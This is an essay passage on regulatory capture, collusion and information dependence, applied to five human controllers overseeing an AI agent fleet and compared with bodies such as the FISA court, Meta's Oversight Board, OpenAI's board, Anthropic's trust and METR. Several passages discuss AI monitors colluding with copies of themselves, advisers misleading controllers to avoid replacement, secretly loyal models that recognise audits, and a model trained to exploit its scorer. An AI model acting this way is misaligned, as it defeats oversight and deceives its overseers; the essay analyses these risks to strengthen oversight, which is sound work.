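In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can profit from a government's power to force people to do things. It may seek subsidies, barriers against new rivals, rules that hold back competing products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost the public $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash.

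Voters put up with this because each of them loses little and would need time to find out about it. They also vote rarely, and on every issue at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the people who benefit from the refusals hardly notice.

The same imbalance could arise inside the hypothetical company. Suppose that review costs each of ten product teams $1 million a year in delays, and that dropping it would cost 20 million customers an average of $1 each in failed payments and leaked data. The customers would lose twice what the teams gained. But no customer will spend an afternoon to save a dollar, whereas each team can easily spare someone to argue its case. The controllers would hear only from the teams, so they could get a one-sided picture even if everything the teams told them was true.

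Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, and where the average rail journey was longer, which meant that trucks competed less with trains. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so could compete with the railway between them.

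The Texan rule is hard to explain as a safety measure, but safety could explain the national pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states may have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so looser limits there could have served the public. They also note that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade or so of Stigler's article, and that it adopted new environmental rules despite industry opposition. In later versions of the theory, several groups can compete for a regulator's support, so that none gets everything it wants.

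Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture too readily. A lawyer's letter of 1892, which told a railway president that the railways' regulator would come to see things their way, became a favourite piece of evidence for capture, although it was only a prediction. Carpenter and Moss would require three things from anyone alleging capture:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
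- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift.

Philip Wallach, who reviewed the book, calls this an exceptionally demanding definition because people rarely agree on what the public interest is. But a demanding definition is useful in the case of the five controllers. If they dropped review after a year of lobbying, a critic would have to rule out that the agents had improved enough not to need it before calling the decision capture. A trial with planted faults could settle that question better than a record of the controllers' meetings with product managers.

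Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new regulator, and weak when regulation still does some good, but less than it could. In their book's conclusion, they suspect that weak capture affects most regulatory systems, perhaps all, and that strong capture is far less common. A company that found its controllers favouring the product teams would therefore have reason to reform the group, but not necessarily to abolish it.

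Stigler thought preaching to regulators was pointless and recommended changing what they gain by serving the industry. The company could pay its controllers the same whether the fleet ships code or stands idle. The prospect of future jobs is harder to deal with. Carpenter and Moss cite an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left for a senior post at a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible in that case but unproven.

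Stigler also proposed as a general rule that every industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it. If two governments license the buyers of AI chips, as in Plan A, established AI companies have a motive to ask for conditions that their smaller rivals cannot meet. They could present these conditions as safety measures, and some might really improve safety, so the controllers would need to judge each condition by its effects.

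### Collusion with the overseen

A supervisor can make a private deal with whoever they supervise. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses such deals using a model with a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The agent knows how difficult the work is, but the principal does not. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how difficult it is, and can hide that proof but cannot forge it.

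Tirole's agent, here called the supplier to avoid confusion with AI agents, runs part of the company's fleet. A job costs the supplier $60,000 if it is easy and $100,000 if it is hard, and the two are equally likely. The company needs the job done either way, so it has to pay $100,000 unless it has proof that the job is easy. One of the five controllers inspects each job and finds proof for half of the easy ones, or a quarter of all jobs. If the controller always reports the proof, the company pays $60,000 for those jobs and $100,000 for the rest, an average of $90,000.

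But the supplier gains $40,000 whenever the proof disappears, and would pay the controller up to that much to stay silent. The bribe usually has to be disguised, for example as a consulting contract for a relative, and may be worth less to the controller than it costs the supplier. If it loses half its value, the supplier's best offer is worth $20,000 to the controller. The company can prevent the deal by paying the controller a reward of at least $20,000 for each proof.

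| Arrangement | Reward for proof | Company's average cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | None | $100,000 |
| Supervisor who never takes bribes | None | $90,000 |
| One supervisor, bribes lose half their value | $20,000 | $95,000 |
| One supervisor, bribes keep their full value | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Five supervisors with the same proof, bribes lose half their value | $4,000 to the first to report | $91,000 |

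If bribes keep their full value, the reward for refusing them uses up everything the company saves through supervision, and the company might as well have no supervisor. Anything that makes secret payments harder therefore lowers the reward and saves the company money, even if nobody ever offers a bribe.

The last row shows an advantage of a group over a single controller. If all five hold the proof and only the first to report it gets the reward, the supplier has to give each of them at least as much as the reward to stay silent. It can offer $20,000 of value in total, or $4,000 each, so any reward above $4,000 makes reporting worth more than silence. Shared evidence is much harder to hide, although it was a weakness when the controllers voted. This protection disappears if the five divide up the evidence to judge more independently and only one of them sees each log.

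Collusion may cost even less to prevent when the supervisor monitors effort instead of the difficulty of the job. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that in such a model, the possibility of collusion adds no cost if the supervisor's report is "hard" information. A digitally signed log entry is hard, while a controller's impression that the supplier seems honest is soft. Rewards work badly for soft reports, because a controller who earns $20,000 for each suspicion has a reason to report many, whether or not they are justified.

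When the supervisor is itself an AI model, the company cannot calculate the reward so easily. It can train a monitor to report misconduct, but it does not know what, if anything, would make the monitor keep quiet, so it cannot tell how much training is enough. A monitor might also let through the work of another copy of the same model without any exchange of favours, if both picked up the same goal in training. Tirole concluded that organisations exposed to collusion tend to fall back on impersonal rules. For a fleet, that would mean giving some decisions to simple programs that check for a fixed condition and have no discretion to trade for favours.

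### Dependence on the overseen for information

Rewarding controllers for honesty does not help if they have never seen the evidence, because they have nothing to hide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. When a minister signs whatever the officials recommend, the minister has formal authority but the officials have real authority.

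Approving the fleet's recommendations without investigating them may be sensible, but the results then depend mostly on the fleet's goals. Suppose the five controllers investigate 5% of decisions themselves, always get those right, and accept the fleet's recommendation on the rest. If 90% of the recommendations are what the controllers would have wanted, they get what they want in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9, or 90.5%, of decisions. Investigating twice as many would raise that only to 91%. But if the share of good recommendations fell to 50%, the controllers would get what they wanted only 52.5% of the time, even though their formal powers had not changed.

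An AI adviser's good record is weak evidence about its goals. Suppose the controllers think there is a 10% chance that their adviser would mislead them on a decision that matters greatly to it, such as whether to replace it. An honest adviser and a treacherous one would both answer routine questions well, so after 1,000 good answers to such questions the chance is still 10%.

Experiments suggest an adviser with the wrong goals could do real damage through argument alone. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had more than 1,200 people take a quiz. Some chatted with a partner who tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid extra for succeeding. About 68% of the time, people gave the answer Claude argued for, compared with 60% for the human persuaders.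 Claude raised people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it steered them towards right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it steered them towards wrong ones, compared with people who had no partner.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is a problem for anyone who relies on briefings, because conscientious readers want specific claims.

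An adviser can sway people without arguing, simply by suggesting what to write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue for that side, and their opinions in a later survey had shifted the same way. Most did not notice that the assistant was slanted. A controller who drafts a decision with the fleet's help could be swayed in much the same way.

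The people in these experiments had little at stake and had not used the model for long. The five would know their subject better, and over the months they could learn where their adviser tends to be wrong. But the adviser could also learn what convinces each of them, and today's models are much more capable than the ones in the experiments. People in the experiment by Carro and colleagues judged better after reading a debate, so the five could appoint a second adviser, preferably a model from another developer, to argue against the first.

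Controllers can lose their independence without anyone intending it, because training a model on their approval may reward persuasive briefings. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes such cases. They require intent because an industry may benefit from a policy by coincidence, and the benefit alone does not justify an accusation. A company that only wants to know whether its controllers still judge independently does not need to establish intent. It can measure how often they reject recommendations that testers have deliberately made bad.

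### Controllers who want power for themselves

Besides coming under pressure, controllers may themselves be the danger. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize control of a country. Even the harshest rulers have needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse to take part. If AI systems can do those jobs, a ruler no longer needs people's cooperation.

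Suppose a plot needs 100 people to keep quiet and do their part, and each independently has only a 2% chance of refusing or talking. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 13%. If 100 copies of one AI model replace them and all decide alike, the chance is 98%. Adding people makes the plot more likely to fail, even if each is quite obedient, but adding copies that decide alike does not.

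Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A leader might build AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader, as a head of state might with a robot army. Someone might give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve everyone but actually serve one person. Or a few people might have exclusive access to abilities, such as planning or hacking, that nobody else can match. If the fleet were far ahead of all others, the five controllers would have this exclusive access from the start.

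In Alex Kastner's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, 2025), an AI company's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, and uses his position to make the company's next models secretly loyal to him. A government committee later takes away his special access and decides everything by vote. But the committee depends on the models for advice, so he keeps the real authority, and over the following years comes to dominate the government as well.

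The AI Futures Project sets out several assumptions behind this story. The first two are that developers can give an AI the goals they want, and that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. The project acknowledges a tension between these, since it is hard to instil a goal reliably without being able to check the result. The others are that one company is well ahead of its rivals, and that its chief executive wants power and takes the chance to get it. Assuming that AI does not take over by itself, members of the project guess that the probability of a chief executive becoming dictator is between 2% and 20%, and higher if small groups count too.

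This tension should also worry a chief executive who is plotting a coup, because an AI that is secretly loyal to him looks the same from the outside as one that is using him for its own ends. He would have to rely entirely on loyalty he could not verify, which might deter him if he were cautious. If it did not, the rest of the world would face the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI with power and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check, which makes it easier for a misaligned AI to take over for itself.

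### The risks of wider access

Giving many people access to a powerful system is the obvious way to prevent a few from misusing one, but the more people have unrestricted access, the more likely it is that one of them will use it to do something terrible, such as attack a power grid or create a disease. This risk is the strongest argument for narrow control, and the argument holds even if the controllers are not especially virtuous.

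If each group with unrestricted access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one group does so that year is about 0.5% with five groups and 99.3% with 5,000. Even a 5% chance that a small group of controllers would seize power looks tolerable compared with 99.3%.

If the other groups can defend themselves and stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the chance of a catastrophe with 5,000 groups falls from 99.3% to 4.9%, about the same as the assumed chance of a seizure of power. The choice between narrow and wide access therefore depends largely on whether defence can keep up with attack. That may vary by danger, since defenders can repair software quickly once they know of a flaw but need much longer to vaccinate a country.

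Different users can also have different levels of access. Thousands of companies can use a model that refuses to help with weapons, while only a few people need a version without that restriction. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing the most powerful abilities among several independent parties, which could include courts, legislatures and outside watchdogs, so that no group has them alone. This would multiply the number of groups with dangerous access by perhaps ten, rather than by thousands. It would help against a coup only if those parties did not all answer to the same person.

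### Remedies and their weaknesses

If copies of one model all act alike, they can all refuse an order as well as obey it. Developers could train every model to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own leaders, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's constitution for Claude already contains such a rule, which explicitly covers Anthropic itself. Models that all followed this rule would be a greater obstacle to a ruler than reluctant officials, who can be replaced one at a time.

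However, whoever controls the training can remove the rule. In the scenario, the chief executive gets help from an unrestricted model of a kind that developers make for internal use. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests requiring every sufficiently powerful model, including those inside the company, to follow the published rules. A long document of rules can contain a clause that settles conflicts in the chief executive's favour, and the public will not find that clause by reading only a summary. The word "illegitimately" is also hard for a model to apply during a constitutional crisis, when both sides claim the law supports them. One reason to keep such rules few and narrow is that if nobody can override them, nobody can correct their mistakes.

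Logging every command that controllers give the fleet would make it riskier for them to plot. The AI Futures Project wants tamper-proof oversight of all employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives, by the time AI systems can conceal their goals. It also thinks that ideally no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system, so that nobody could disable all of it.

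Logs deter a controller only if someone independent reads them, and in AI 2027 only the committee's members and their staff can. Readers also see a command only after it has been given, which may be too late. A monitoring system that no one fully understands would be hard to sabotage but also hard to repair, and a gap between two of its parts could go unnoticed for years.

Rotation works mainly against collusion, because secret deals depend on future favours. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example cannot pay the controller upfront but can provide favours worth $1,000 a month while the controller stays in office. Silence is worth $40,000 to a controller with 40 months left and $10,000 to one with 10 months left. A $20,000 reward for reporting would persuade the second controller but not the first.

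Rotation makes controllers more dependent on the fleet, because a controller three months into the job knows less about it than one who has served for three years, and relies more on its briefings. Controllers who expect to leave soon must also consider their next job, which may be with someone they now oversee. The company could forbid such jobs for a few years, but this would put off good candidates. If only the people rotate, the AI adviser will have the longest memory in the group. Regularly replacing it with a model from a different developer would help, as long as the two models do not share faults.

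Some evidence suggests that an outside audit can detect disloyalty in the models themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

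Outside auditors would therefore need far more access than companies usually give, and the people who decide how much access they get may be those with the most to hide. The model was also not very good at concealing its planted goal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, rival companies audit the disloyal model with weaker AIs and find nothing, because the model recognises the tests. The scenario is fictional, but a real auditor whose tools were much weaker than the model would also struggle to tell a clean result from a successful deception.

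Auditors are supervisors too, so Tirole's argument applies to them. If the company chooses its auditor and can decline to renew the contract, the auditor can earn another year's fees by reporting favourably. A government or an industry fund could pay the auditor instead, with a bonus for each hidden loyalty the auditor finds and can prove. Since real hidden loyalties may be rare, the payer could have some models trained with harmless ones and mix them in with the models awaiting audit. An auditor who found nothing year after year would then lose the work.

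## What the record of small oversight bodies shows

Auditors who depend on a client for their next contract have a reason to be lenient, but some publish harsh findings anyway. This section compares how six small oversight bodies have behaved under this kind of pressure. Two of them, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, are outside the technology industry. The court decides whether the government may secretly monitor suspected spies and terrorists. The committee sets interest rates. It does not oversee another organisation in quite the same way, but its few members control something that affects a whole country and sometimes have to refuse what an elected government wants.

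Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep Facebook and Instagram posts. The other three bodies watch AI companies: OpenAI's board as it was in November 2023, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic in 2026.

| Body | Size | Strongest power | Who chooses the members | Financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | 11 judges | Refuse permission to monitor someone | The Chief Justice | Salaries that Congress cannot reduce |
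| Bank of England committee | 9 members | Set the interest rate | Mostly the government | The Bank has its own income |
| Meta's Oversight Board | About 20 members | Restore or remove a post | At first Meta, later mainly the board itself | A trust that Meta funded |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | 6 directors | Dismiss the chief executive | The board itself | Outside directors held no shares |
| Anthropic's trust | 5 seats | Elect and remove most directors | The trustees | Trustees should have no financial interest |
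| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff | Publish its conclusions | Anthropic invited METR | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models |

### What the surveillance court did not see

A single judge usually decides an application to the surveillance court after hearing only from the government, because the target must not find out. The judge relies on the FBI to report the facts that weaken its case as well as those that support it.

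In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported on the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He found 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency, which might have changed how the court saw some of his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email to describe Page as "not a source". The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement, and the government conceded that at least the last two applications lacked a sufficient basis.

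Four different judges had approved the four applications. They could have prevented the surveillance, but they added little protection because they all relied on the same people for their facts, like Dietrich and List's jurors who share one misleading report. Horowitz's office found the errors because it could go beyond the applications, examining more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 witnesses. Its report appeared three years after the first order, too late to prevent the surveillance.

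FBI rules required agents to keep a file supporting every factual claim in an application. When Horowitz's office checked 29 other applications, the FBI could not find the file for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The Justice Department later judged very few of these errors to be material. Still, a fairly small sample showed that the safeguard the judges relied on was not working as they assumed, and the court could have asked for such a sample years earlier.

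Congress had already tried to give the court a second point of view. Since 2015, the court has had a panel of outside advocates, and it must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must list every advocate appointed and state how many times the court decided against appointing one, which makes it harder for the court to neglect the advocates without anyone noticing.

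An advocate might not have helped in the Page case, which depended more on facts than on a new question of law. An advocate who read the same application as the judge would also have missed whatever the FBI left out. An AI adviser that argues against the fleet's recommendations would have the same weakness if it saw only the fleet's summary, so the five controllers at the hypothetical company would need to give it the raw logs.

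### Company boards that learned too late

Boards inside technology companies have had similar trouble getting information. When Meta's Oversight Board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, Meta declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions. It also failed to mention cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. The board learned how large the programme was only after the Wall Street Journal published leaked documents, and then complained publicly that Meta had not been fully forthcoming.

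OpenAI's directors could remove the head of the company, but they heard about its most important product when the public did, according to Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman. She has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had much better access. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

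The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' are. It also guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

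Readers can judge this part of the argument for themselves, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

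This arrangement is better than silent redaction because readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust. Anthropic also has a serious reason for withholding evidence. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the evidence could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and asks them to share reasoned conclusions.

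Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this approach is premature. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the accounts should contain, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could simply confirm or refute. If evaluators do not disclose how they reached their judgements, other researchers cannot use those judgements to develop better standards.

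The difference between an opaque judgement and an open one can be small but important. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the private one but would have left readers more certain than the company was, which only someone with access to both versions could point out.

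### The power to refuse and the power to advise

How often the surveillance court refuses applications depends on how one counts, and the U.S. Department of Justice's report to Congress for 2025 gives two counts. By the first, the court received 257 proposed applications to monitor or search. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39% of them.

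The second count starts from the final applications, which the government files after hearing the court's questions and concerns. Of these, 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified only eight, or about 3%. Much of the court's influence comes earlier, because the government must submit a draft at least a week in advance and then revises or withdraws drafts it expects the court to reject. The second count leaves out those changes, so a critic who saw only that count could reasonably conclude that the court approves nearly everything.

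Like the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's requests, the second count does not by itself show that the overseer is lax. The 39% does not prove rigour either, because a shorter reporting deadline and a new limit on what the FBI may collect can each count as one modification. The court can also correct many drafts and still miss a fact that was left out of all of them.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on a very small number of cases. In 2021, it received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, or about one for every 50,000 appeals. It overturned Meta in 14 of the 20 (70%), but it deliberately chooses difficult cases, so that rate can't be applied to Meta's decisions as a whole. When the board selects a case, Meta reviews the post again before any ruling and often finds that its original decision was a mistake.

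A decision by Meta's Oversight Board can affect more than one post if Meta applies it to identical posts or accepts the policy advice that comes with it. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post itself unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to give a written response to the advice. In June 2023, the board ruled that Meta must take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also advised Meta to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

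Larger decisions can bypass such a board completely. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, but the board had no power to delay them. The five controllers would be in the same position if they could veto any single action by an agent but someone else could rewrite the specification.

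METR cannot order Anthropic to act, so its influence depends on whether people with power over the company, such as directors, customers or governments, read its reports and act on them.

### Who appoints the people at the top

Unlike METR, Anthropic's trust has power over the company it oversees, but only indirectly, through the company's board. Anthropic created the trust to balance the public's interests against those of its shareholders. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and an arrangement meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic planned to give the trust its power over the board in stages, as time passed and funding grew.

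By October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the trust could elect and remove a majority of the directors. It holds this power through a single share with no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who thought a model was unsafe would therefore have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace the directors and hope that the new ones acted in time.

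An empty seat can weaken this power. In early October, before the share sale, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others until the vacancy was filled.

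The trust shares power with seven of Anthropic's founders. They own a company that holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast that vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' special vote ends once fewer than three of them have been in that company for 90 days in total succession, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

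Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, which protects the company from investors who want it to cut spending on safety, but only if the founders resist the same temptation. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but each held about 240 million shares at the time of the filing and would still have about 48 million left. The trustees, who should have no financial stake, would be a more independent check if the founders could not overrule them.

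People have disputed for years whether Anthropic's founders can overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier essay, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company's 2026 S-1 filing gives much more detail. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of votes on certain matters, agree with them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

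Requiring employees' consent is a real obstacle, but employees also own shares and may side with a chief executive they admire. The agreement that governs the trust was still private in October, according to loops, so outsiders could not check everything. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. This keeps the company from filling the trust with its friends, but a trustee who annoys the others can lose the post within a year. Judges on the surveillance court serve for up to seven years, so they have less reason to please one another.

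No public dispute has yet tested the trust. Its directors may have changed the company's decisions in private, or may have had no reason to object. Until the trust publicly opposes something the founders want, its formal powers are the main evidence of its strength.

### When a small board opposed its company

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Altman, who was one of the other two. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

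The directors had full formal authority to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business, and the outside directors held no shares in the business, so they had little to gain from its growth. But the board couldn't run the company without its employees, many of whom stood to become rich from a planned share sale. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them.

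One interpretation is that no small board can remove a popular chief executive when a lot of money is at stake. Another is that these directors prepared badly. They gave the staff little explanation and appointed two interim chief executives within three days. With better evidence and a successor the employees respected, they might have succeeded. One episode is not enough to tell which is right.

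Altman's dismissal was also not a clear test of a safety veto. A law firm that reviewed it in 2024 attributed it to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

OpenAI kept a small group in charge when it reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. The foundation's safety committee gained the authority to halt the release of a model. At first, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied before the change could go ahead, and they obtained commitments that the directors would consider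 only the mission when deciding safety questions. The 2023 board had no comparable support from an outside authority.

METR's disagreements with Anthropic ended more quietly. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that assessed, among other things, the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that part and judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse questions, and a framing that could have affected the answers. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

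Anthropic did not end its relationship with METR after METR's criticism in May. In September it promised permanent access for outside evaluators, and in October it announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. This is the most encouraging response by any of the technology companies, although the criticism was relatively easy to accept. METR had disputed the quality of an argument and the position of a threshold. It had not asked Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, and had no power to force a withdrawal.

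Anthropic also accepts that evaluators need independence, and says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Accenture, a consulting firm, will help evaluate its models, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. This choice may test the principle of independence, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and so has an interest in the industry's success that METR, a nonprofit, does not share in the same way. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, or settled who should pay for them.

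### Central banks, the best case for narrow control

Independent central banks are probably the strongest evidence that a few insulated experts can do a job better than the politicians who appointed them. Ben Bernanke, one of Anthropic's trustees, used to chair one such bank, the US Federal Reserve.

The economic argument begins with a promise that governments find hard to keep. A government can create some extra jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. In a simple version of a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, the government's benefit in a year is

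6(π − π<sup>e</sup>) − π²/2

where π is the inflation rate in per cent and π<sup>e</sup> is the rate that people expect. The first term is the gain from surprising people, and the second is the harm done by inflation itself. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing 6% inflation. But people understand this and expect 6%, so there is no surprise and no gain. The country gets 6% inflation for nothing, and the government's benefit is −18.

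In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who cares less about the extra jobs than the government does. If the banker gives the surprise a weight of 2 instead of 6, inflation is 2% and the government's benefit, by its own measure, rises to −2. The government does better by handing the decision to someone who disagrees with it, as long as it cannot take the decision back.

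An AI company has a similar difficulty when it promises to pause if a model fails a safety test. If a model does fail and a rival is close behind, the company may gain by going ahead anyway. Employees and governments can foresee this and discount the promise. Controllers who gain nothing from a release, and whom the company cannot easily dismiss, would make the promise more credible.

The evidence on inflation favours independent central banks, though it is not conclusive. A 1993 study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7% and 9% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

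Adam Posen objected that a country whose banks and voters already dislike inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence mattered little once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Independence also has to hold when the government disagrees with the bank. In March 2021, President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed the head of the central bank two days after the bank raised interest rates from 17% to 19%. By October 2022, official inflation had passed 85%. Energy prices pushed up inflation in many countries that year, but in Britain it peaked at 11%.

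A small committee can also act fast. On Sunday 15 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero. Congress passed its main relief law twelve days later. Another advantage is secrecy, since the surveillance court's judges can examine evidence that a public hearing would expose. Expertise can also matter more than size. A larger but less specialised committee might have missed the weakness that a few METR staff with the right expertise found in Anthropic's use of a survey.

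Central banks, however, have an unusually favourable task. The British government sets the Bank of England a target of 2% inflation, and the committee chooses the interest rate to meet it. A separate statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month, so nobody has to trust the committee's own account of how well it is doing. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why. The committee can also reverse a mistaken rate rise at a later meeting, though the economy may take a year or two to respond.

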